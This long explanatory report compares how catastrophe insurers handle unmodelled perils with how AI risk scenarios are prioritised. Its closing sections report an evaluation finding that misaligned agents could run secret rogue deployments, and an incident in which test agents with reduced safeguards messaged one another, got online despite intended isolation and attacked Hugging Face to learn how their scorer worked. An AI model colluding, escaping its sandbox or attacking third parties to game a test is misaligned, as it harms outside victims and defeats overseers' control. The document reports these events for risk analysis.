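# How Catastrophe Insurers Handle Unmodelled Perils, and What This Offers AI Risk Prioritization

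## Catastrophe models and the problem of choosing among AI risks

A catastrophe model is software that simulates many possible disasters, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, and estimates the insured loss from each. Insurers use these models to set prices, limit how much risk they take on in one place and decide how much capital to hold. No model covers everything, and a source of loss that the models in use do not represent is called an unmodelled peril. Insurers still receive claims for these losses, so they have had to develop ways to deal with them. People trying to prevent disasters caused by AI face a similar difficulty, with fewer models and much less experience.

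### Who carries the risk

An insurer collects premiums from households and firms and promises to pay for certain losses. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so an insurer with many customers can predict its yearly losses from them fairly well. But a hurricane can damage thousands of its customers' houses in one afternoon. To survive such an event, the insurer buys reinsurance, paying a reinsurer a premium to cover part of its losses, often the part above some threshold.

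Most of these firms license their models from specialist vendors. *Managing Physical Climate Risk* (Golnaraghi, Nunn and colleagues, 2018) names AIR Worldwide, RMS and CoreLogic, which all date from the 1980s, as the largest. Big reinsurers and reinsurance brokers also build their own models, especially for regions that the vendors do not cover. Regulators check that insurers can pay their claims, and some regulators certify a model before insurers may use it.

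Lloyd's of London is a marketplace of many separate insurance businesses. Its members provide the capital and form syndicates to accept risks. A syndicate arranges its own reinsurance and manages its own claims, but it is not a legal entity, and it forms for a single calendar year (Lloyd's, *Understanding our marketplace*). In practice, most syndicates continue from one year to the next. A company called a managing agent runs the syndicate from day to day and employs the underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price. The Corporation of Lloyd's oversees the market, which took in £34.7 billion of gross premium in the first half of 2026 (Lloyd's, *Lloyd's market delivers solid first half performance*, 2026).

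Lloyd's policies are backed by three layers of money. The first is the syndicates' own assets, which Lloyd's put at £95.3 billion at the end of 2025 in *Capital structure*. The second is the £31.1 billion of capital that members have deposited, and no member's deposit can be used to pay another member's claims. The third is the central assets, which the Council of Lloyd's may use when a member cannot pay. This third layer gives every member some stake in whether other syndicates have overlooked a peril.

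### From a simulated storm to a loss curve

A catastrophe model starts with a catalogue of thousands of invented events, which the vendor generates using the record of past disasters. Each hurricane has a landfall point, a direction and a peak wind speed, and each earthquake has an epicentre and a magnitude. The vendor does not change the catalogue between runs, so insurers using the same model face the same events and can compare results. The first part of the software, the hazard module, then calculates how hard each hurricane's wind blows at every insured address, given the roughness of the ground, or how strongly each earthquake shakes it, given the soil.

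The model next estimates damage. The insurer must supply the location and insured value of each property, at least. Construction type, year of building and roof type also help if the insurer knows them. A vulnerability curve, which engineers derive from tests and past losses, converts the local conditions into a damage ratio, the share of the building's value that the event destroys. Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) warns that when details of a building are missing, the model usually fills in an estimate without showing any extra uncertainty in the results.

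Third, the financial module applies the policy terms. It subtracts deductibles and applies limits to calculate what the insurer owes (the gross loss), then what remains after its reinsurers have paid (the net loss). The output is an event loss table with one row for each simulated event. Sorting the rows from largest loss to smallest and keeping a running total of their yearly chances produces the exceedance probability curve, or loss curve, which shows the chance that a loss will reach or exceed any given amount within a year.

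Five invented events are enough to show how this works. Suppose an insurer covers property in one coastal city and the region around it.

| Invented event | Yearly chance | Insured loss | Chance × loss | Chance of a loss this large or larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hurricane hits the city | 0.1% | $1,000m | $1.0m | 0.1% |
| Large earthquake | 0.4% | $600m | $2.4m | 0.5% |
| Strong hurricane hits farther down the coast | 1% | $300m | $3.0m | 1.5% |
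| Moderate earthquake | 2% | $100m | $2.0m | 3.5% |
| Weak hurricane | 5% | $40m | $2.0m | 8.5% |

Plotting the last column against the loss column gives the loss curve, which here has five steps. Adding the chances ignores years with two disasters, but this matters little when the chances are this small. Modellers also draw a second curve for the total of all losses in a year. The fourth column sums to $10.4 million, the average yearly loss. An insurer that charged exactly this much each year would break even over a very long run, though its losses would be low in many years and very high in a few.

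The 1-in-200 loss has a 0.5% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year, so the insurer reads down the last column to 0.5% and finds $600 million. The return period of that loss, the inverse of its yearly probability, is 200 years. The term "return period" misleads people because such losses need not come 200 years apart, and it applies only to the perils and places in the analysis. The Lloyd's Market Association compares each combination of region and peril to a hundred-sided die, so a firm exposed to ten of them should expect a "1-in-100" loss about once a decade.

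Suppose the vendor left out a river flood with a 0.4% yearly chance and a loss of $800 million. Adding it raises the average yearly loss by $3.2 million, or almost a third, to $13.6 million. The flood also takes second place in the table. The chance of losing $800 million or more is now 0.5%, so the 1-in-200 loss rises from $600 million to $800 million. The chance of losing $600 million or more is now 0.9%, or roughly 1 in 110. The flood risk existed before it was added to the model, so the insurer had been charging too little and holding too little capital (European rules and Lloyd's both start from the 1-in-200 year), and it could not have learned this from the model's output.

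A peril can raise the average yearly loss without changing the 1-in-200 loss. If the flood were much rarer and much worse, with a 0.05% chance and a loss of $5 billion, the average yearly loss would still rise, to $12.9 million. The 1-in-200 loss would stay at $600 million, because the chance of losing $1 billion or more would be only 0.15%, below the 0.5% that defines a 1-in-200 loss. An insurer that watched only the 1-in-200 figure would therefore miss the flood, even though it would cost more than eight times the loss the insurer had prepared for.

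An insurer also cannot account for a missing peril by calculating its 1-in-200 loss separately and adding that to the existing figure. In a worked example from the Lloyd's Market Association, a set of Californian earthquakes has a 1-in-100 loss of about 11,000 and a set of American hurricanes has one of about 12,500. Their combined 1-in-100 loss is about 13,500, far below the sum of about 23,500, because bad earthquake years and bad hurricane years seldom coincide. To find the combined loss, the insurer has to put all the events into one table and sort it again. This requires a probability and a cost for each event, which the insurer lacks for an unmodelled peril.

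Reinsurers also need the whole curve because the average loss doesn't show how much they will have to pay. If a risk produces no loss in nine years out of ten and a $100 million loss in the tenth, the average is $10 million a year. A reinsurer that covers $20 million of loss above the first $20 million would pay the full $20 million one year in ten, even though the average is too low to trigger its cover. The value of such a contract depends on the far end of the curve, where the guide calls models "always … fairly weak". It adds that no model can give the worst case for a portfolio, and that the only sensible answer, if asked for one, is a total loss.

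### Why insurers adopted the models

Before 1992 most insurers estimated catastrophe losses from their own past claims. Underwriters recalled in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that some carriers tracked their exposure with pushpins in a map, and that some reinsurers judged an insurer by its market share and insured values in each state. Past claims were a poor guide in Florida, which had seen few hurricanes for some twenty years while many houses were built along its coast. Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall south of Miami on 24 August 1992, Karen Clark, the founder of the modelling firm AIR, faxed her clients an estimate of $13 billion in insured losses. She had about 30 clients, mostly London reinsurers, and one of them bet her five pounds that losses would not exceed $6 billion, as she told Insurance Journal in *‘The Phones Started Ringing Right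 Away’* (2022). Insured losses reached $15.5 billion. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) gives an official count of at least 11 insurer failures and an industry count of at least 16 for 1992 and 1993. Rating agencies and company boards began to demand estimates of catastrophe losses, and first reinsurers, then insurers, adopted the models.

One good estimate is weak evidence for a method, and this one was still $2.5 billion too low. A better argument for the model was that it had treated such a storm as ordinary. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, note that the model's catalogue already included Florida hurricanes with insured losses above $40 billion, and Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, told actuaries that Andrew "was not a rare event". It is harder to say how much the models have helped since then. Churney and Ma partly credit them with the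 fact that only three Florida insurers, all very small, became insolvent after the record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. But by then Florida had also set up a state reinsurance fund and tightened its building codes, and new reinsurers had brought more capital to Bermuda.

### Dividing effort among AI failure scenarios

An AI failure scenario describes how AI systems, or people using them, could cause large harm. A model might help a novice make a weapon, or a company might lose control of software agents it has deployed. AI laboratories, governments and charitable funders have limited money, staff, computing power and attention for preventing or limiting such harm, and they must divide these among scenarios, some of which are much clearer than others. For some scenarios, a researcher can write several hundred harmful requests and count how many a model refuses. Other scenarios have no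 agreed measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found converging support for some of the properties that would make loss of control plausible and mixed evidence for others, and called for better tests before anyone draws firm conclusions.

Researchers tend to work on the scenarios that are easiest to measure. The best evidence comes from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests that give a model a score) by how well researchers understood the risk in question. For 170 of these, the designers had specified the risk and its triggers in advance. Another 33 were designed to find new forms of a risk that people already expected, five to test for failures well documented elsewhere in machine learning but mostly absent from safety testing,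 and two to find behaviour that nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues describe the usual test prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement". Some of this imbalance is unavoidable because designers have to choose something to test for, and the number of benchmarks is only a rough proxy for the number of people or dollars devoted to each kind of risk.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with the dangerous capabilities listed in the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. It found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. This result deserves less weight than it seems to, because well over half of the questions came from one general-knowledge exam that was not written to test for loss of control. Benchmarks designed for AI agents cover loss of control better. *Taxonomy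 and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists 40 core benchmarks as of May 2026, of which six had autonomy and control as a main subject and nine had the safety of several agents acting together.

The imbalance matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they decide whether to release a model, even though the tests miss risks that arise in new domains and tasks.

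Ease of measurement is probably not the only cause. *Brainrot* (2026) also points to regulation, which directs work toward the harms it names, and to the rewards for quick progress in universities and companies, but it does not test these explanations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives lead corporate laboratories to neglect harms from products already in use. These harms are not obscure, and some have reached the courts.

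Some alignment researchers make a stronger complaint about their own field. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a forum post from December 2024, assumes that researchers mostly choose tractable problems over the ones that decide whether humanity survives, and concedes that many of them would disagree. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, from November 2025, argues that solving problems decision makers can easily see and understand mainly brings advanced AI sooner, and that the most valuable work is to make the obscure problems visible to them. If that is right, work on the measurable scenarios could increase the risk from the others, which is a much stronger claim than that the others get too little attention.

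An insurer whose model omits floods still has to decide what to charge, which policies to refuse and how much capital to keep. It can add a loading to the modelled price, exclude floods from the policy, estimate the cost of one described flood, or hold capital against the losses the model omits. A laboratory or funder has to set a budget for scenarios with no loss curve. Could any of these practices help it choose the amounts, and what would have to be true of AI risk for them to apply?

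## What makes a peril unmodelled

Disasters in 2010 and 2011 caused large losses from perils that insurers had not modelled. The term "non-modelled risk" came into wide use afterwards, as Latchman (2014) recalled on the blog of the model vendor AIR. In 2014 the Association of British Insurers published a guide to such risks, written by 35 people from insurers, reinsurers, brokers, Lloyd's, consultancies and model vendors, including AIR.

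The guide's definition includes any potential non-life insurance loss from a catastrophe that is "not explicitly covered by a company's use of existing catastrophe models" (reported in Carrier Management, 2014). The definition depends on each company's use of models, so the same peril can be unmodelled for one insurer and modelled for another. For example, two insurers may license the same software, but only one may pay for its flood module.

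Because the definition in the guide says "explicitly", a peril that a model covers only by accident is also non-modelled. For example, the past losses used to build a wind model's vulnerability curve may include water damage that nobody recorded separately. The model would then cover a little flooding, but flooding would still be non-modelled, and an insurer that added a full flood estimate on top would count part of the flood loss twice.

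The guide sorts the gaps into four kinds. Each corresponds very roughly to a different stage of a model's calculation, as these hypothetical examples show.

| Kind of gap | Example | Where the loss drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Regions and perils | Floods in a country for which no vendor sells a flood model | The catalogue contains no such events |
| Secondary perils and effects | Fires that start when an earthquake breaks gas pipes | The hazard module calculates only shaking |
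| Classes of business | Yachts that a hurricane wrecks in a marina | The vulnerability curves describe only buildings |
| Coverages | Income that an undamaged hotel loses while floods close the roads | The financial module pays only for damage to the hotel |

The Lloyd's Market Association's guide to uncertainty in catastrophe models also counts missing exposures as a cause of non-modelled losses, according to Bacani in *LMA unveils new catastrophe modelling guide*. If an insurer forgets to enter a warehouse in the software, the software estimates no loss for it, however good the model is. That mistake doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds above.

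### Tohoku and Thailand

When the Tohoku earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, vendors had well-established models of Japanese earthquakes, but none of the widely available ones represented tsunami damage, Latchman wrote. In the guide's terms, the tsunami was a secondary effect. A model could have had a very similar earthquake in its catalogue and still have underestimated the loss because it left out the tsunami. An insurer would have seen a loss figure for Japanese earthquakes with no sign that it was incomplete.

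Thailand flooded later that year, and no commercial model of Thai floods existed. This gap in the regions and perils that models covered was probably easier to notice, because an insurer that looked for a modelled loss would have found none. But few firms look closely at places they consider low-risk, which the actuarial consultancy Milliman calls "cold spots". Milliman's *Catastrophe models Traps and pitfalls* cites the Thai flood, an Australian flood and the earthquakes in Christchurch, New Zealand, as reminders that cold spots can produce significant insured losses. It also treats Christchurch as a sign of how subjective the line between hot and cold spots is.

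Lloyd's *Catastrophe Modelling and Climate Change* (2014) puts worldwide insured catastrophe losses in 2011 at more than $127 billion, a record at the time. That total includes shaking damage in Japan that the models did cover, so it doesn't measure unmodelled losses alone. Still, Insurance Day's *Non modelled loss and cat modelling* judged that modellers would remember the year as much for what their models missed as for what they captured.

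Both disasters fit the definition, but Latchman's remark about Tohoku concerns widely available vendor models. The tsunami was a modelled peril for any reinsurer whose private model included tsunamis, even though most of its clients had no figure for it.

### Neighbouring terms

An unmodelled peril may be familiar to everyone. People have long known about tsunamis and river floods, so neither the tsunami nor the Thai flood was an unknown unknown, meaning a source of loss that nobody has thought of. Every unknown unknown is unmodelled, but when an insurer can name an unmodelled peril, it can exclude it or make a rough guess at its cost.

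The two were not emerging risks either. Insurance Day describes emerging risks as new and unforeseen, with potential costs that nobody fully knows. "Unforeseen" is too strong, because reinsurers publish reports about these risks, but newness seems essential. The broker Guy Carpenter expects that risks from new technology will stop being called emerging as insurers learn more and build credible models, as happened with aviation. By that standard, the Thai flood was an old risk that had never had a commercial model.

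An event not in data (ENID) is absent from the historical record used to make an estimate, and insurers often add a separate charge for such events. Before Hurricane Andrew, insurers had no claims on the scale of the largest Florida storms in AIR's catalogue, so those storms were in the model but not in the data. Conversely, a river that floods the same town every ten years appears repeatedly in an insurer's claims files but may still have no model.

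A wrong parameter also differs from an unmodelled peril. The British guide excludes uncertainty in a model's output from its definition and treats it as a matter of checking the model's accuracy, according to Insurance Day's *Culture shift needed to benefit fully from new catastrophe modelling technologies*. The Lloyd's Market Association likewise lists non-modelled losses separately from errors in property data, event frequency, vulnerability and financial calculations.

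*LCM Forecast Returns 2027* (2026) sets out Lloyd's test for wrong parameters. Each syndicate raises its losses from US windstorm by 25% and reruns its capital model. It then does the same for its next most important region-peril, a pairing of place and hazard such as Japanese earthquake.

Suppose the coastal insurer whose model omitted an $800 million flood ran this test. Raising hurricane losses by 25% increases its average yearly loss from $10.4 million to $11.9 million, but its 1-in-200 loss stays at $600 million because an earthquake sets that figure. Raising earthquake losses by 25% instead increases the 1-in-200 loss to $750 million. The insurer would learn how much underestimating hurricane losses could hurt it, but neither run would reveal the flood, because its modelled loss is zero and stays zero when raised by 25%.

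The two problems can be hard to tell apart for secondary effects. The Tohoku gap was missing tsunami losses, but it could also be described as a wrong parameter, with the earthquake model's damage ratios set too low near the coast. Raising those ratios would have been a poor repair, because tsunami damage depends on the height of the ground and the distance from the sea, and a model that calculates only shaking does not account for either.

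### Secondary perils and their share of losses

"Secondary peril" is the term most easily confused with "unmodelled peril", and some people use it to mean the same thing. *Modelling it all* (Lampen, Lowe et al., 2022), which drew on interviews with 14 industry experts and a survey of 24 practitioners, most of them in Europe, found no official definition. Some people mean a peril that causes smaller losses than others, some mean one that follows from another event, and a few mean one that the industry models badly. The term can also cover any combination of these. The paper's table of published definitions shows the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority applying it to risks that standard models do not capture, to the secondary effects of primary perils, or to both.

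The reinsurer Swiss Re instead classifies perils by type of event. In *Wildfires, storms, floods contribute to record 92% of global insured losses*, a release posted on PreventionWeb, it counts every natural peril as secondary except earthquakes, tropical cyclones and European winter storms. This definition doesn't depend on how well a peril is modelled, so hail is secondary even for an insurer with an excellent hail model, and earthquakes are not secondary even in a country with no earthquake model.

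The definitions matter because the best-known figures depend on them. According to Swiss Re's review of 2025 disasters, secondary perils caused 92% of the $107 billion in insured natural catastrophe losses, the highest share on record. The Los Angeles wildfires cost insurers about $40 billion, more than any other wildfires in Swiss Re's records. Severe convective storms (thunderstorms with hail, tornadoes or damaging winds) cost $51 billion worldwide. Floods cost $3.4 billion, down from an average of $15.4 billion over the previous five years.

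Models of American wildfires and convective storms exist, and Lloyd's now requires simulated losses for both, so the 92% is not the share of losses that models missed. The figure also depends heavily on hurricanes, and none made landfall in the United States in 2025. Secondary perils cost about $98 billion that year. If they cost the same in a year when total losses reached $320 billion, Swiss Re's peak scenario for 2026, their share would be about 31%. Swiss Re notes that tropical cyclones are still the largest contributor to long-term average losses.

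The share was lower in other years, but still large. Lampen and colleagues quote figures of 73% for 2021 from Swiss Re and more than 60% for 2020 from the broker Aon, which may have used a different definition. *Reinsurance still built for the big one* (Recamara, 2026) reports that severe convective storms have cost American insurers more than $30 billion in every year since 2020. By mid-August 2026, that year's losses had passed $35 billion, according to an estimate from the broker Gallagher Re reported in *US severe convective storm (SCS) industry losses exceed $35bn in 2026* (Willard, 2026). Gallagher Re later put insured losses from all natural catastrophes worldwide at $92 billion for the first nine months of the year, 29% below the ten-year average (*Gallagher Re*, Claims Journal, 2026), so American convective storms made up more than a third of the total.

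These numbers support a narrower complaint, which Recamara attributes to the broker Marsh Re, that secondary perils now drive most North American catastrophe losses while models and reinsurance are still designed around rare, very large events. Marsh Re arranges reinsurance, so it has a commercial reason to point out gaps in cover, but simple arithmetic shows how such a gap can arise. A reinsurance contract that pays only when a single event costs more than $300 million pays nothing for ten hailstorms of $50 million each.

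Some of these perils may also have models with outdated parameters. Insured losses from convective storms in Europe are growing by about 10% a year, and Swiss Re finds that growth in insured property explains less than half of the increase. It suggests that the storms themselves, or the vulnerability of buildings to them, may be changing. If so, a model fitted to older storms would underestimate hail losses even though it covers hail.

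Lampen and colleagues partly explain the weaker models. Insurers and vendors put their modelling resources into the perils they regard as primary, and poor data then make the others harder to understand and price. Calling a peril secondary because its models are poor can therefore help keep those models from improving.

### How a peril comes under formal oversight

A peril can have a model for years before anyone requires insurers to use one. The Lloyd's Catastrophe Model (LCM), which combines syndicates' estimates of natural catastrophe losses, historically concentrated on five main region-perils: Atlantic hurricane, US and Canadian earthquake, European windstorm, Japanese earthquake and Japanese typhoon. In September 2023, Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd's puts secondary perils to peak status in warning on climate change* (2023) reported that Lloyd's was considering an expansion. Lloyd's decided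 the following March to add US flood, US severe convective storm, US wildfire and New Zealand earthquake, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd's expands peak-peril oversight to widening catastrophe roster* (2024).

New Zealand earthquake is the only peril on the list that Swiss Re would class as primary, and it is there more because of geography than because of the type of peril. It joined the list thirteen years after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake.

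Syndicates now send Lloyd's tables of simulated losses for each of the four added region-perils, as they do for the main five. Everything outside the main five, such as a Thai flood, goes into a category called "Rest of World", for which they submit a combined set of simulated losses. For the 2027 forecasts the category still includes the four additions, but Lloyd's will remove them when it collects figures for policies in force during 2027. Syndicates report terrorism and cyber attacks in separate returns.

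The instructions also specify which peril a secondary effect counts under. Syndicates must include flooding from a hurricane's rain in their Atlantic hurricane losses and exclude it from their US flood losses. Without this rule, a syndicate could count that flooding twice or not at all.

The four perils added to the list still do not have equal standing with the main five. To check that the market is not taking on too much catastrophe risk, Lloyd's divides the 1-in-200 loss from the main five, after reinsurance, by required capital plus expected profit. That loss excludes the four additions, so it would not change if a syndicate wrote much more wildfire business. If the syndicate's required capital rose as a result, the ratio would fall. The calculation that sets capital does cover the wider range of perils. Lloyd's is still checking the new figures, and *2027 Capital & Planning* (2026),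 another set of its instructions, asks for extra detail on the four so that Lloyd's staff can validate the syndicates' simulations.

Lloyd's uses a Model Completeness Questionnaire to look for what the returns leave out. One difficulty is that a syndicate may include some catastrophe losses in its capital model under another heading. It might treat most hail claims as "attritional", the industry's term for routine smaller losses, or record a flooded factory as a single large loss. The syndicate's total would then be roughly right, but its catastrophe figures would be too low. In *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*, Lloyd's tells syndicates to make every effort to include such losses in their catastrophe returns, for all region-perils and within a reasonable time.

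Syndicates complete the questionnaire in the third quarter of each year. Earlier versions asked about their position on 1 January. The 2026 version asks for their latest view of risk, ideally the one behind their next business plan, and makes the questions on the four added region-perils compulsory. Lloyd's Market Association's *Replay* (2026) records a session on 9 July 2026 in which two Lloyd's specialists took heads of exposure management through the template and explained how Lloyd's uses the answers. The exercise relies on what syndicates know about their own models, so it is likely to work better for misclassified hail than for a peril that nobody at the syndicate has considered.

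Lloyd's undated *Catastrophe Risk Operational Framework (CROF)* grades how complete a syndicate's view of risk is on four levels. At the lowest, the syndicate assesses completeness with simple methods and may cover only standard lines of business and major regions. At the second, it can demonstrate that its view is complete, with extra modelling or adjustments for key perils. The third requires modelling or adjustments for every material peril, and the syndicate must justify which perils are material without relying on model output, since it could otherwise dismiss an omitted peril because the model shows no loss from it. At the highest, the syndicate keeps reviewing whether it models the right perils, considering both emerging risks and changes in its own business.

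## Which AI failure scenarios have a model and which do not

A model of AI risk can have the same four kinds of gap as a catastrophe model. It may omit a peril, meaning an entire scenario, or a secondary effect, such as damage to bystanders. It may omit a class of business, such as ambulance services in a model that covers banks, or a coverage, such as deaths in a model that counts only money. Estimates can also rest on very different kinds of evidence, as six commonly discussed scenarios show.

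| Scenario | Best support for an estimate | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of a major AI provider | Loss data, mostly borrowed from other technology failures | How much each customer depends on AI |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | A causal model | The chance of an extreme year |
| AI help with biological weapons | A controlled experiment on one step | How many people would try, and the harm if one succeeded |
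| Misaligned agents acting in secret | Expert judgement, informed by tests and incidents | A probability and a cost |
| Loss of control over self-improving systems | Expert judgement | A link from faster AI research to harm |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Nothing | An event to count or a unit to measure |

The table runs from the most evidence to the least, which is not a ranking by danger.

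### Provider outages and CyberCube's framework

An outage at an AI provider is the scenario closest to what insurers already cover. Thousands of organisations depend on a few AI models, so one failure could bring claims from many policyholders at once. CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models to insurers, regards such an outage as a new version of a familiar exposure. But the data are limited. Writing for CyberCube in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum point out that an outside scan can show that a firm uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but cannot easily show what for. A firm that uses it to polish emails would lose little in a day without it, while one that uses it to approve payments might have to close.

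Outages can also have non-technical causes, which a model fitted only to power cuts and software faults would miss. Customers had access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for three days in June 2026 before it became unavailable. It returned on July 1 after negotiations with the US government. Laux and colleagues call this the first time the government directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model.

The US Treasury runs the nearest thing to a pricing exercise. Each year it describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and requires most insurers that sell the relevant commercial cover to estimate their losses from it. In the 2026 version, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and use malware to disable a large cloud provider, which takes up to 168 hours to recover. The exercise estimates the losses from one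 event but not its annual probability, and it concerns a cloud provider, whose customers only partly overlap with an AI provider's.

CyberCube's own framework covers much more than outages. It sorts AI losses into six "event families".

| Event family | What goes wrong | One of CyberCube's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way developers build or train the AI creates legal liability | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors |
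| Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information from the AI | Deloitte's partial refund for a report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | The AI itself makes a bad decision | An airline's liability for a refund that its chatbot promised |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A $243 million verdict over a fatal Tesla crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI or manipulate it | A $25.6 million theft using faked video colleagues |
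| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model or one of its suppliers fails | The withdrawal of Fable 5 |

An insurer then fills in a grid of these six families against 11 types of policy, marking each box as covered, excluded or unclear. The grid helps the insurer find silent cover, meaning exposure to a peril that a policy neither names nor excludes. The document is presented on its cover page as a framework for "quantifying" AI risk, but it contains no event frequencies or modelled losses, so it provides only an outline for a catastrophe model's event catalogue.

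It also has no family for self-improving AI, loss of control or gradual loss of human influence, though it mentions biological agents under physical perils and treats AI agents as possible attackers. These omissions are only weak evidence that the scenarios are unlikely, because CyberCube's clients want to know which policies might have to pay. Modelling a disaster large enough to bankrupt every insurer is of little use to an underwriter.

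### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

The most detailed public estimates are for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does.

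Suppose 100 gangs each launch 20 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The average yearly loss is $20 million. If AI raises each of the four numbers by 20%, the loss roughly doubles, to $41 million.

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps, using a standard list of 14 attacker tactics. The attacker has to succeed at every step in the model, so the chance of overall success is

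P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

An attacker with an 80% chance of success at each of five steps completes the attack 33% of the time. Raising the chance to 90% at each step increases that to 59%, so a little help with every step can matter more than a lot of help with one.

The figures for a world without useful AI come from records of past attacks and expert review. Experts then estimate how each figure would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks. The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. These experts covered only one of the nine models, ransomware against small firms. That model required about 50 estimates from each expert, with a discussion and a second round. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and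 one human expert checked for implausible answers.

With the AI of autumn 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine models, most for phishing, but fell for top-level espionage and for ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, whose estimates often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline and so cut off the high-loss tail.

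The simulated experts' estimates may also have been too low elsewhere. In the one model that both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in losses, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities were mostly similar, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is about eleven times smaller.

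An insurer could not use these results as a loss curve. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the ranges reflect the experts' uncertainty but not the natural variation in each quantity. The output is therefore an uncertain estimate of the average yearly loss, and an insurer cannot derive a 1-in-200 loss from it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

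The models have all four kinds of gap. The team favoured attacks that had happened before, so it was less likely to include unprecedented ones. It sorted possible victims into four groups but built no model for the group containing transport and emergency services. It counted only economic damage, though it noted that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. The models also left out a secondary effect, which became apparent seven months later when AI agents attacked a company without any human attacker.

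The estimates are also dated. They assumed that the best AI could solve 55% of the tasks in one benchmark and 12.5% in the other. By August 2026, OpenAI was warning that its forthcoming Astra system might have reached its "critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Murray and colleagues' estimates for an AI that solves every task in both benchmarks are probably a better guide now. These are higher, and the human experts' estimates are also more uncertain.

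### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

For biological weapons, the strongest evidence concerns a single step, whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble those needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

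With only nine successes, the trial could detect nothing smaller than a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, which suggested a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also more likely to get through 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. But the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source.

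This is better evidence than a benchmark score because it measures what people did. It still falls far short of an estimate of yearly risk, because the 1.4-fold increase applies to an unknown baseline. Calculating the risk would require knowing how many people would try to make a weapon, how many would succeed without AI, and how many people each success would kill.

The models in the trial are also well behind current ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats the company's newer models as "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its published list of severe risks and the abilities that trigger safeguards, defines that level as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. This rating determines which safeguards a model needs, but it doesn't measure how much more often a novice would succeed.

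### Misaligned agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

A misaligned AI agent pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In February and March 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated whether such agents could operate in secret inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored these models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. The report gave no probability or cost for such deployments.

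Companies could leave the project silently before approving the release of their information, and METR admits it omitted some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported and not very relevant. The resulting judgement is still useful because outsiders seldom see such models, but it would be hard to turn into a number.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended most agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages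 for one another and to get online.

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found them. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable, so the finding about motive is less certain than the finding that the attack happened. CyberCube lists the same incident as an automated decision failure in which one agent stole information to cheat on a test.

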